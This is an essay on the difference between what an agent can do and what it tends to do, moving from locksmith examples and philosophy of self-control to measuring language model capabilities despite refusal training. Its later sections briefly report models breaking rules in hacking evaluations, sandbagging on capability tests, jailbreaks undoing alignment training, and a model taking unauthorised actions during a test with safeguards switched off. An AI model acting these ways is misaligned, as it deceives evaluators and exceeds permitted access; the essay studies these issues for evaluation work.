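The conditional analysis has a similar problem with dispositions. A wine glass stuffed with packaging won't break if struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packaging masks the glass's fragility, meaning it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith have used this idea to preserve the link between ability and trying. Roughly, they hold that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries to. A gymnast on a rocking boat keeps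 her ability to do a handstand even if she falls every time she tries, because the rocking only masks it.

This works well for the locksmith whose hands shake at the door, because his horror interferes with his skill as the packaging interferes with the glass's fragility. It works less well for the humane locksmith and the man with the sweets, because neither makes an attempt that anything could interfere with.

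Fara replies that a thing has no disposition to behave a certain way in conditions it can't be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall can't be dropped, so it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Similarly, a man who can't try to touch a spider has no disposition to touch it when he tries, so Fara can agree with Lehrer that he lacks the ability. The humane locksmith would then lack the ability to burgle. But Randolph Clarke objects that this would also make salt insoluble whenever it was in an unbreakable container. Vetter and Jaster share his doubt, and it seems wrong that salt could stop being soluble without the salt itself changing.

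Vihvelin looks instead at the mechanism inside the agent. If a coma damages whatever makes Betty's arm rise when she tries to raise it, she has lost the ability. Another kind of coma might leave that mechanism intact and only prevent her from trying. Vihvelin thinks the right description of this second case depends on the context. A neurologist testing the nerves in Betty's arm might say that she is able to raise it but unable to try, while a nurse who needs her to raise it would say that she can't. The nurse has in mind a larger bundle of dispositions, including those for forming intentions in response to desires and beliefs and for reasoning about what to do.

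The humane locksmith seems to have the whole bundle of dispositions. He reasons about what to do, forms intentions and acts on them, and he leaves other people's jewellery alone because he cares about its owners. Vihvelin's account therefore seems to imply that he is able to burgle, even in contexts where we would call Betty unable to raise her arm.

Vetter and Jaster reply that intact mechanisms aren't enough for ability. They imagine a coma that prevents Betty from having any mental states but leaves intact everything that would lead her from one to another. If she could start adding 279 and 315 in her head, she would get 594. But she can't start, so in a good sense she can't do the sum. They conclude that, in one important sense of "ability", an agent must be able to initiate the action. A locksmith for whom burglary is truly unthinkable doesn't meet this requirement.

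Some recent theories leave the case of Lehrer's man open. In 2017, Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that someone is able to do a thing if some action is practically available to her and she does the thing if she tries that action. Taking a red sweet presumably isn't available to Lehrer's man, but the proposal doesn't explain what makes an action available, so we would have to decide separately whether an unthinkable act is.

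On a later theory by Romy Jaster, as simplified by the Encyclopedia, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. Suppose we consider 100 situations in which the locksmith is as humane as he is now. He intends to burgle in none of them, so he has no success rate. If we add 20 situations in which he has lost his horror and intends to burgle, and he succeeds in 19, his success rate is 95 per cent. Whether he has the ability to burgle therefore depends on whether we count situations in which his character has changed.

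The table applies each account to both honest locksmiths.

| Account | What it requires | Horror stops him before he tries | His hands fail when he tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | He would succeed if he tried | Can burgle | Can't burgle |
| Skill alone, as in *Agency and Practical Abilities* | He has the skill, whatever stops him using it | Can burgle | Can burgle |
| Specific ability | Burgling the house is an option for him tonight | Can't burgle | Can't burgle |
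| Fara's dispositions | He is disposed to succeed when he tries, and trying is possible | Can't burgle | Can burgle, but horror masks the ability |
| Vihvelin's dispositions | His mechanisms for acting and choosing are intact | Probably can burgle | Can burgle, but horror masks the ability |
| Vetter and Jaster's requirement | He can also initiate the act | Can't burgle | Meets this requirement |
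| Jaster's success view | He succeeds often enough when he intends to | Depends on the situations counted | Depends on the situations counted |

### Comparing him with the burglar

Most of the disagreement about the humane locksmith is over whether to hold his character fixed when we ask what he can do. If we imagine him with the same skill but without his horror of burglary, he can burgle the house, and he differs from an equally skilled burglar only in what he will do. If he keeps the horror, the locksmith lacks an ability that the burglar has.

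That extra ability is odd because it involves no further skill. The burglar can bring himself to try to rob the owner because he lacks the concern for her that would make him unable to do it. On Aquinas's account, this lack of concern is a defect, while on an account that requires the agent to be able to try, it gives the burglar an ability that the locksmith doesn't have. Both descriptions can be true, since lacking one thing can make another possible.

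Cruel people may also lack abilities that humane people have. A hardened burglar may be unable to bring himself to return the jewellery, however sorry the owner is to lose it, while the locksmith would readily return it. So even if humane people lack some abilities, it doesn't follow that they can do fewer things than cruel people.

Which sense of "can" matters depends on why someone is asking. A householder about to hand over her keys wants to know whether the locksmith could bring himself to rob her. A company hiring someone to test its security by breaking in wants to know whether he has the skill. The conditional analysis is close enough for that purpose, and Harding and Sharadin think a version of it is close enough for language models. A gang of burglars looking for a recruit would have to consider both skill and willingness. They could teach a willing beginner to pick locks, but the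 humane locksmith already knows how, so they would have to change what he cares about.

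## What restraint does to an agent

A gang would have less trouble with a different honest locksmith, one who would quite like the jewellery. While mending a bedroom window lock, he sees a ring on the dressing table, thinks how easily he could take it, and goes back to work. His restraint has kept him from getting the ring. It may also have made him less of an agent, as a muzzle makes a dog less able to bite, or he may be the same agent with an ability he didn't use that afternoon. A stronger claim is that agency requires restraint, because if a creature followed every urge, urges would occur in it but it would not itself act.

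### Self-control and temperance

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes two kinds of people who refrain from acting badly. The self-controlled person has bad appetites but doesn't act on them, while the temperate person has none and wouldn't enjoy what they lead other people to do. Aristotle reserves temperance for the pleasures of food, drink and sex, so applying the term to a ring stretches it.

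An owner who watched the locksmith all afternoon might not be able to tell whether he was self-controlled or temperate. A self-controlled locksmith might give in to a bigger ring, or to the same ring at the end of a bad week, while a temperate one wouldn't want the ring whatever its size. This gives a householder reason to agree with Aristotle that the temperate man is better.

Yet many people would give more credit to the man who had to struggle. Philippa Foot argued in *Virtues and Vices* (1978) that whether he deserves more credit depends on where the difficulty comes from. Poverty makes honesty harder, so a poor man who leaves the ring alone shows more honesty than a rich man who does. But if he struggles only because he is fond of taking other people's things, the struggle shows that his honesty is incomplete.

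Around the same time, John McDowell argued that the attraction of a wrong act gives a virtuous person no reason at all to do it, rather than a reason that is outweighed. If McDowell was right, the two locksmiths differ in what they take into account, even before either has resisted anything.

The two men may be equally good at picking locks, but only the self-controlled man has practised resisting the desire to steal. If both ran into serious debt at fifty and began to want their customers' jewellery, he might cope better because of his thirty years' practice. People can resist a desire well or badly, so this kind of restraint is an ability too, and a temperate person may never have needed to develop it.

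### The wanton

On Frankfurt's theory, someone can be a person without inner struggle. In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he notes that people have desires about their desires. A man may want to eat cake and also want not to want it. If he wants a particular desire to move him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A wanton is a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts all very young children, all non-human animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults as wantons.

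He illustrates the idea with three drug addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. All three take the drug, but only the unwilling addict can say that he was moved by a force other than his own.

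A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. A wanton burglar could plan a burglary for two weeks, then abandon it because his fear of the dog outweighed his greed. But he couldn't abandon it out of a desire not to be moved by greed. On Frankfurt's account, this makes him less than a person, even if he is a superb burglar. This reflective restraint thus helps to make someone a person without adding to his skills.

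Frankfurt adds that some people are kind when they want to be kind, and nasty when they want to be nasty, without needing self-control. The temperate locksmith can therefore be a person even though he never struggles. A burglar who is glad that greed moves him can be a person too, because Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions needn't express a moral view and may even be capricious.

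### Unity and the consistent villain

Christine Korsgaard gives endorsement a larger role in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She argues that a movement is my action only if it comes from me as a whole, not just from some impulse in me. To be a whole, I need to choose among my impulses on a principle I am prepared to apply on other occasions. Otherwise there is no difference between me and whichever impulse is strongest.

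Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees a book in a shop window and goes in, then meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and his head hurts too much to study. He acts on each impulse as it comes and accomplishes nothing. If she is right, acting for ends one endorses is what unifies an agent. Restraint must be part of this, because a principle that never ruled anything out wouldn't unify anyone.

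But a consistent villain also seems unified. G. A. Cohen raised this objection to Korsgaard's earlier theory in a commentary published with her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). He imagined an idealised Mafioso who endorses a code of strength and honour and keeps to it even when he is frightened or would rather stay at home. By Korsgaard's standard, the Mafioso seems to be more of an agent than Jeremy.

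Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's code places him under real obligations, but that he would give it up if he reflected long enough. He would have to ask why his code, or anything else, gives him reasons to act. She thinks he would find that he must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to set himself ends, and that he can't consistently value his own without valuing everyone else's. She defends this last step, the most controversial, by arguing that reasons are public, so one person's reasons can also be reasons for others. But a villain might insist that his humanity matters to him simply because it is his. Even if her argument succeeds, it seems to me to show only that the Mafioso hasn't thought hard enough, not that he lacks unity as an agent, since he could follow his code consistently for decades.

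In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates makes the related argument that even a gang of robbers must treat one another justly to get anything done. This is plausible, but they don't need to treat the people they rob justly. Similarly, a villain may need harmony among his own desires without needing any harmony with his victims.

For Aristotle, self-control in the strict sense means standing by the right choice, and only incidentally by any choice at all. In a play by Sophocles, Neoptolemus agrees to trick a sick man out of his bow and then can't bear to go on lying. Aristotle doesn't count this as weakness, because Neoptolemus broke his resolution for the sake of something noble. By the same standard, a burglar who pities an old woman but forces himself to rob her as planned isn't strictly self-controlled. Still, he may be using the same ability as the locksmith who leaves the ring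 alone. If so, resisting one's desires is a two-way capacity that can serve either honesty or crime.

### Giving up an option

People can also restrain themselves by making themselves unable to do something later. Jon Elster calls this precommitment, and in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he uses Homer's Ulysses as the model. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. While the ropes hold, he can do less than anyone else on board, but only he hears the song, and he survives. In a similar example from Frankfurt, a physician wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, and he may first make it impossible for himself to take any.

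The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up an option can also help a person in dealings with others. Suppose a locksmith earns £80 for a call-out and could steal another £500 from the house. The owner believes that any locksmith who could profit by robbing her would do so, so she hires nobody and he earns nothing. If he could give up the option of robbing her, and she could see that he had, she would hire him and he would earn £80 instead of nothing.

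One way to do this is to leave a deposit with a trade association, which keeps the money if he is caught stealing. If half of all thefts come to light, a theft gains him £500 but costs him half the deposit on average. Leaving aside conscience and prison, he can therefore expect to lose money by stealing if the deposit is above £1,000. The deposit leaves him as skilled as before and still able to steal, whereas the ropes take away Ulysses' specific ability to steer towards the Sirens. A humane locksmith doesn't need a deposit to keep him honest, but he may need one to get work, because owners can't see that he is humane.

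Precommitment, or giving up an option in advance, can help an agent achieve bad ends as well as good ones. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but nothing would hold him to the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him if he talked. A gang can similarly make a recruit commit a crime in front of witnesses so that he won't dare inform on the gang.

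Elster had treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to think that many of them were a way for some people to bind others. Established locksmiths who require a deposit only from newcomers likewise restrain other people.

### Whether reason and ends change the skill

*Additive Theories of Rationality* (Boyle, 2012) criticises theories that describe perceiving and desiring without any reference to reflection on reasons, then add reason as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates them. On a similar view of skill, the locksmith and the burglar have the same lock-picking ability with different ends and restraints added to it, and either man could change his ends without changing how he picks locks. Conscience would then restrain the locksmith as a deposit does, without altering his skill.

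Boyle argues that additive theories have two problems, which resemble classic objections to Descartes' separation of mind and body. First, they must explain how reason could influence perception and desire in the right way if it were independent of them. If the locksmith's conscience merely pushed against his greed, it would be one more force acting on him. But he left the ring because he understood that it was hers. Second, they must explain what entitles a reasoning person to call the creature whose desires he oversees "I" rather than "it". When the locksmith says "I wanted the ring", he doesn't mean that an animal in his care wanted it.

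Boyle proposes a transformative view instead, on which being rational changes what perceiving and desiring are. Ward's *Transformative Embodied Cognition* applies the contrast to the skills people use in dealing with their surroundings, which are close to lock-picking. He argues that recent work on the body's role in thinking tends to treat reason as a separate layer on top of these skills. On a transformative view, being rational changes the locksmith's skill itself, so it differs from a well-trained monkey's skill with rational supervision added.

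But burglars can reason too. If rationality transforms lock-picking, it does so for both men, so it distinguishes them from the monkey but not from each other. An argument about rationality in general therefore doesn't show that the burglar has a different capability. That would also require showing that an agent's particular ends transform his skills. McDowell's claim about virtue comes closer, but it concerns what a person counts as a reason, not how he picks a lock.

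The transformative view also has critics. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk, argues that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense that we do, they don't perceive at all. But it is hard to believe that a dog catching a ball doesn't perceive it. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, finds an additive element in Boyle's own later work, where basic self-awareness is part of the human mind's nature but the capacity for reflection is a further accomplishment.

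A mixed view of this sort also fits burglary. The burglars Nee and colleagues studied had probably learned what to notice by burgling. If one of them reformed and began advising householders, he would still spot a weak window at a glance, and his new scruples would change only what he did about it.

### Resisting temptation or having less of it

Psychologists have studied whether people with good self-control behave more like Aristotle's self-controlled person or his temperate one. These studies can show people's propensities, meaning how strongly they tend to behave in certain ways, more easily than their abilities.

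In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave electronic organisers to adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, and analysed data from 205 of them. Their average age was 25, and about three quarters were students. The devices signalled seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires and tried to resist about 42 per cent of them. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and 70 per cent of the rest.

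Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their self-control. Hofmann and colleagues did not find that high scorers resisted conflicting desires more often or more successfully, which counts against the idea that they were better at resisting. People one standard deviation above the average had weaker desires than people one standard deviation below it (3.88 against 4.20 on a scale from 0 to 7) and reported less conflict (1.02 against 1.21 on a scale from 0 to 4). They also resisted less often, even at the same level of conflict (35 per cent of desires against 42). The article's text reverses the two conflict averages, but its regression table makes the direction clear.

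To check whether high scorers had only worried less about the same desires, the researchers asked 69 other people to rate how problematic each type of desire was. People with more self-control tended to have less problematic desires by these ratings too, although the correlation was small (−0.20). The researchers suggest that such people organise their lives to avoid temptation. If so, they resemble the temperate person in having fewer bad desires, but this may be because they plan ahead, as Ulysses did. The study can't establish cause, and people who have few strong desires to begin with would produce similar results.

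The findings provide less evidence about the ability to resist. High scorers weren't noticeably more successful when they did resist, but a week of self-reports can't show how they would cope with temptations they had deliberately avoided. The desires that participants called "irresistible" provide better evidence. When people tried to resist these desires, they gave in only about 26 per cent of the time, according to the researchers' statistical model. So in most cases they were able to resist, and "irresistible" described only how the desire felt.

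The presence of other people also restrained participants, making them less likely to act on their desires whether or not they were trying to resist. Being very drunk made resistance much less effective. Very drunk participants acted on 55 per cent of the desires they resisted and 66 per cent of those they didn't.

Most of these desires had nothing to do with harming anyone. The most common were for food, sleep and drink, and only eight of the desires that participants described in their own words were desires to be aggressive. A person who never has to resist overeating may still have to resist hitting someone.

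Later studies support parts of the picture. *Self-control in daily life* cites the Würzburg sample and two newer ones as evidence that desires are common. In one of the newer samples, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) found that students who met fewer temptations made more progress towards their goals, while those who resisted more did not. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* analysed 41,461 reports and found that people struggled to resist a temptation in 7.1 per cent of them and to get started on something, most often studying, in 17.6 per cent, so self-control also includes getting oneself to act.

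Some measures of self-control mix ability with exposure to temptation. *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life* divided the number of times people acted on a desire that conflicted with their goals by the number of questionnaires they had answered. If two people each answer 40 questionnaires and give in twice, both have a failure rate of 5 per cent, even if one was tempted only twice and the other was tempted 20 times and resisted 18. The error-related negativity is an electrical response in the brain just after a person makes a mistake. Researchers still dispute whether such laboratory measures predict behaviour in daily life, and *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict everyday goal pursuit* concluded that they do not.

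### Empathy on request

Hofmann's participants reported what they did in ordinary life, where nobody told them to resist. An experiment can get closer to measuring ability by asking people to do something they don't usually do. Researchers have tried this with people who have psychopathy, a disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of guilt. *The anatomy of empathy*, a review, describes their ability to violate other people's rights as a sign that they don't respond normally to others' feelings. This is much like saying that a burglar can rob the owner because he doesn't care about her.

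In 2013, Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched clips of hands touching, some affectionately and some painfully. The men first just watched, then were asked to watch again and feel what one of the people in the clip was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the men's own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions were active when they had the experience themselves.

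When the men simply watched, the offenders activated these regions less than the comparison group did. When the researchers told them to empathise, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy tend not to share other people's experiences in this way spontaneously, rather than just lacking the capacity to do so. In the terms used here, the offenders had a weaker propensity but an ability closer to normal.

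The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls a similar interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the results show only brain activity. A man's brain may respond to a slap on someone else's hand without his caring about it. Everyone had also seen the clips before receiving the instructions, so the offenders may just have paid closer attention the second time.

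Studies using other tasks have found a similar pattern. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are explicitly asked to take someone else's perspective, but considerably worse when they aren't. These studies support the distinction between spontaneous and deliberate empathy, though they don't repeat the experiment with the hands.

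If the distinction is right, some offenders may be able to consider a victim's feelings but rarely do so. Their empathy then provides little restraint, because nobody prompts them to use it during a burglary. The 2013 experiment also didn't test whether a man who empathises with someone when prompted is less likely to hurt that person.

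## Measuring what a model can do apart from what it tends to do

Researchers can prompt a language model much as the psychologists prompted the offenders to empathise, and they can repeat and reword the request thousands of times. But if a model refuses to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away their passwords, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have written a convincing one. To find out, researchers need an account of what a model can do that doesn't depend on what it usually does.

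Harding and Sharadin base their account of capability on the conditional analysis of ability. Saying that a model has a capability means, roughly, that it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". Most of their work is explaining what "reliably" and "tried" could mean for a system that may have no intentions.

### Three requirements

They think any account of model capabilities should meet three requirements. The first is that success must be reliable. A program that ignores its input and picks every word at random might produce a perfect phishing email by luck, but nobody would say it is able to write one. A single impressive example is therefore weak evidence of a capability.

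Harding and Sharadin add that the threshold for reliability may depend on the capability. People may reasonably worry if a model produces hate speech under any conditions at all, even if it rarely does so. Harm affects how reliably a model must succeed before we worry, but not how skilled it is at producing the text.

The second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might fail in bad light or when he is distracted, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model that fails at a task with one prompt may show that it has the ability when given another prompt that includes a few worked examples.

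The third is that success must not be coincidental. Kevin might have memorised which vases in the test are fakes, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" whatever he asks, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding anything. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but researchers found in 2019 that simple shortcuts largely explained its scores, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

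Coincidental success is also a problem in tests of hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about how a model may look for the string, and some models break them. A model that cheats may show considerable skill, but perhaps not the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing estimates of what a model can do.

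### What counts as trying

In Harding and Sharadin's definition, a language model tries to do a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They judge such an explanation by how well it predicts what the model would do if the input were different. They don't claim that a language model has a will.

They suggest a two-part test. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when the 23 becomes a 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to say "57" fails the first part because it would still say "57" after the numbers changed. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because rewording the question could change its answer. A model can pass both parts and still get the sum wrong, so a failed attempt can count as trying.

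But the test can misclassify a model. Suppose a model always gives one more than the correct sum. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes both parts of the test and counts as trying to add and failing every time. Yet a model that is always wrong by exactly one can add, just as Hippias could give wrong answers about sums because he knew the right ones. The definition handles this case better than the test. Assuming that the model aims at one more than the sum predicts its answers better than assuming that it aims at the sum, so the first assumption is the better explanation.

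This matters because a model might do worse than it could on a test of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators call this sandbagging, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which explanation is best, and may have to look inside the model. Their test also works poorly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output.

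To test for a capability, Harding and Sharadin would first decide what counts as doing the task, then give the model many requests under several sets of conditions, such as different prompt wordings. They would discard any output that wasn't an attempt, so a refusal wouldn't count as a failure, and check how often the rest succeeded. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. But they warn that the result is less trustworthy if the model attempts only a few of the requests.

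### Models trained to refuse

In one common form of alignment training, people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a second model to predict which output people will prefer, and they use its scores to adjust the first model. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves a model able to produce harmful text but makes it try less often. The training changes the parameters much less than earlier training did, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. A little further training can undo it, and jailbreaks can get around it.

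A filter that blocks harmful outputs works differently, because it acts only after the model has produced them. Harding and Sharadin compare a perfect filter to packaging around something fragile. The model keeps its general ability to produce the text but lacks the ability when deployed with the filter.

The conditional analysis faces a problem if alignment training works perfectly. Suppose a model never tries to produce hate speech, however cleverly anyone words the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so on the conditional analysis it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin say we would nevertheless want to say the training had removed it. Lehrer's example of a man who would take a red sweet if he chose to, but can't choose to, raises the same difficulty.

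They suggest adopting the fix that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for people, which requires that some suitable action be practically available to the agent. For a language model, they would measure an action's availability by how likely the model is to take it. This seems to me to give up much of what made the analysis attractive, because it makes propensity part of capability again. If a model must be likely to do something to be able to do it, then a model that becomes less willing also becomes less capable.

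An ordinary language model gives every possible next piece of text at least some probability. If an action counted as unavailable only when its probability was zero, no amount of training would make any text unavailable. Such models can get close to the perfectly obedient refuser but can't fully match it. The practical question is how much effort it takes to get the harmful output.

Researchers can measure that effort more easily in a model than in a person. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, because its parameters have changed. But they think that if a little fine-tuning enables a model to do something, that is indirect evidence that the original could do it. Similarly, if the humane locksmith lost his horror of burglary overnight, he wouldn't need lessons to rob a house, but that doesn't show he could have brought himself to do it the day before.

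### One harm rate, two models

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests. Model A attempts 2 per cent of them and succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. Model B attempts 80 per cent and succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts. Multiplying attempt rate by success rate shows that each model causes harm in 1.6 per cent of cases, or 16 of the 1,000 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
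| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 20 | 800 |
| Successes | 16 | 16 |
| Harm rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Expected successes if it attempted every request | 800 | 20 |

Model A rarely attempts harm but usually succeeds when it does, while Model B attempts it often and usually fails. The last row shows that if a jailbreak made each model attempt everything without changing its success rate, Model A would do harm 800 times in 1,000 and Model B only 20 times. Better refusal training would help with Model A but could prevent at most 16 successes for either model. Teaching Model B new skills, perhaps for some harmless purpose, could make it far more dangerous even if it became no more willing to do harm.

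The example also shows that it is hard to measure a model's skill when it refuses most requests. Model A succeeded in 16 of only 20 attempts, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. For Model B, with 800 attempts, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.2 per cent. The 20 requests that Model A attempted may also be unrepresentative. If they were the mildest of the 1,000, they may have been the easiest too, and its success rate on the others could be much lower than 80 per cent.

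Some published measures count only one of these two rates. Harding and Sharadin quote a 2023 jailbreak study by Zou and colleagues that recorded a success whenever a model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful behaviour, because some models would give better bomb-making instructions than others. Model B would look forty times worse than Model A by that measure, even though they do equal harm.

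A prompt can change how often a model attempts a task or how often it succeeds when it tries. According to Harding and Sharadin, showing a model worked examples helps partly by getting it to attempt the intended task. Asking it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it tries, but doesn't make an attempt more likely. If someone reports only that a new prompt doubled the harm rate, readers can't tell which of the two rates changed.

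### Two response curves

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to measure propensities as well as capabilities. Their starting point is a formula from educational testing, which gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If b is 0 and a is 1, the chance is 50 per cent at an ability of 0, 73 per cent at 1 and 88 per cent at 2, and it keeps rising as ability increases.

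A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best choice. Someone too averse to risk takes the $10, and someone too willing to take risks picks the $500. Success requires a level of risk aversion within a certain band, which here runs from −3 to 1.

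For a band from l to u, their formula multiplies two curves, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper limit:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

θ now stands for the strength of the propensity. Half the width of the band is r = (u − l)/2. The adjusted slope is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. The factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 at the middle of the band, however narrow it is. Together, these adjustments also keep the probability close to 0.5 at the two limits.

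In the example, r is 2 and a is 1, so a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. An agent with a propensity of −1, in the middle of the band, succeeds with probability 1.00. At a propensity of 1, the band's upper limit, the falling curve has dropped to one half and the probability of success is about 0.54. At a propensity of 2, outside the band, it is about 0.17. As a reckless agent becomes more cautious, its choices improve until it reaches the middle of the band and then get worse.

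Capabilities and propensities have curves of different shapes, but mathematically a capability is a propensity with no upper limit. As the upper limit u rises, the falling curve approaches 1 everywhere, a′ approaches a, and A approaches 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − l)), which is the capability formula with l as the difficulty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues present this as an advantage, because one framework then covers both, but it also means that we can't prove a difference in kind from the mathematics.

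*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of test questions, brings measuring ability and measuring propensity even closer together. It covers 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and psychopathy. Each question penalises a propensity in one direction only. For instance, a question might penalise agents that are too cautious but not those that are too reckless. On any single question, more of the propensity therefore either always helps or always hurts, and the hump appears only when one combines questions of both sorts.

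A better reason to distinguish ability from tendency is that an agent can usually use less of an ability than it has. A strong locksmith can press lightly on a delicate pin, so his strength isn't a drawback. A locksmith who tends to press hard will keep breaking picks, and if he reliably pressed lightly whenever a lock required it, we wouldn't say he had that tendency. Similarly, a burglar can get better at opening locks without robbing more houses, but he will rob more if he becomes more inclined to.

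### What the propensity experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, all easy enough that a wrong answer was more likely to reflect a bias than a lack of ability. Another language model, GPT-4.1, estimated the range of propensity levels that would lead to the right answer to each question.

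They then instructed each model to show a propensity at one of seven strengths, from −3 to +3, and also tested it without instructions. They estimated which strength best explained each model's right and wrong answers. In most cases the estimates followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, but there were exceptions, such as a correlation of only 0.12 for one model on introversion. Llama 3.2, one of the smaller models, scored −2.79 without instructions, close to the risk-taking end of the scale.

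These results show that the same model can behave recklessly or cautiously on request, and that it is hard to keep ability out of a measure of propensity. Llama 3.2 kept holding back from answering beyond its knowledge even when the researchers told it to do the opposite. They couldn't tell whether it was resisting the instruction or wasn't capable enough to follow it.

The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions about short passages. Half couldn't be answered from the passage, so a model had to know when to decline. For each model, a statistical program learned to predict success from ratings of the questions. Its score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program averaged between 0.67 and 0.69 using ratings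 of the abilities each question required. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge, raised the average by about 0.02.

On six existing tests not designed around propensities, the extra ratings barely improved predictions when the program had already been given questions from the same test (a gain of 0.0015). When it had to predict results on a new test, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. The improvement is real but small, and it is indirect evidence because the program received ratings of what the questions demanded, not measurements of the models' propensities.

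A language model also supplies those ratings, and they can be rough. When Romero and colleagues had a newer model rate 8,374 of their questions, its ratings matched both ends of the intended band exactly for 30.5 per cent of them and were within one point at both ends for 83.2 per cent. None of this work measured how often a model would do serious harm, and a preference for red pots over blue ones may be much easier to shift than a tendency to refuse.

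### Testing before and after safeguards

Evaluators ask developers to test a model both before and after adding safeguards, because one test can't measure both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. Testing Model A without safeguards would measure its skill, since it could attempt far more requests, while testing it with them would measure how much harm still gets through. A developer who ran only the second kind of test might rate Model A as safe as Model B, then discover the difference when somebody published a jailbreak. OpenAI also checks that new models resist jailbreaks found in earlier tests.

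Testing without safeguards has its own risks. OpenAI describes an exercise in which AISI switched off the classifiers that screen GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking, "to measure underlying capability", and gave the model live internet access. While looking for a way into a simulated network, the model took two actions that AISI hadn't authorised. AISI thinks this may have happened partly because it hadn't said explicitly how the model was allowed to use the internet.

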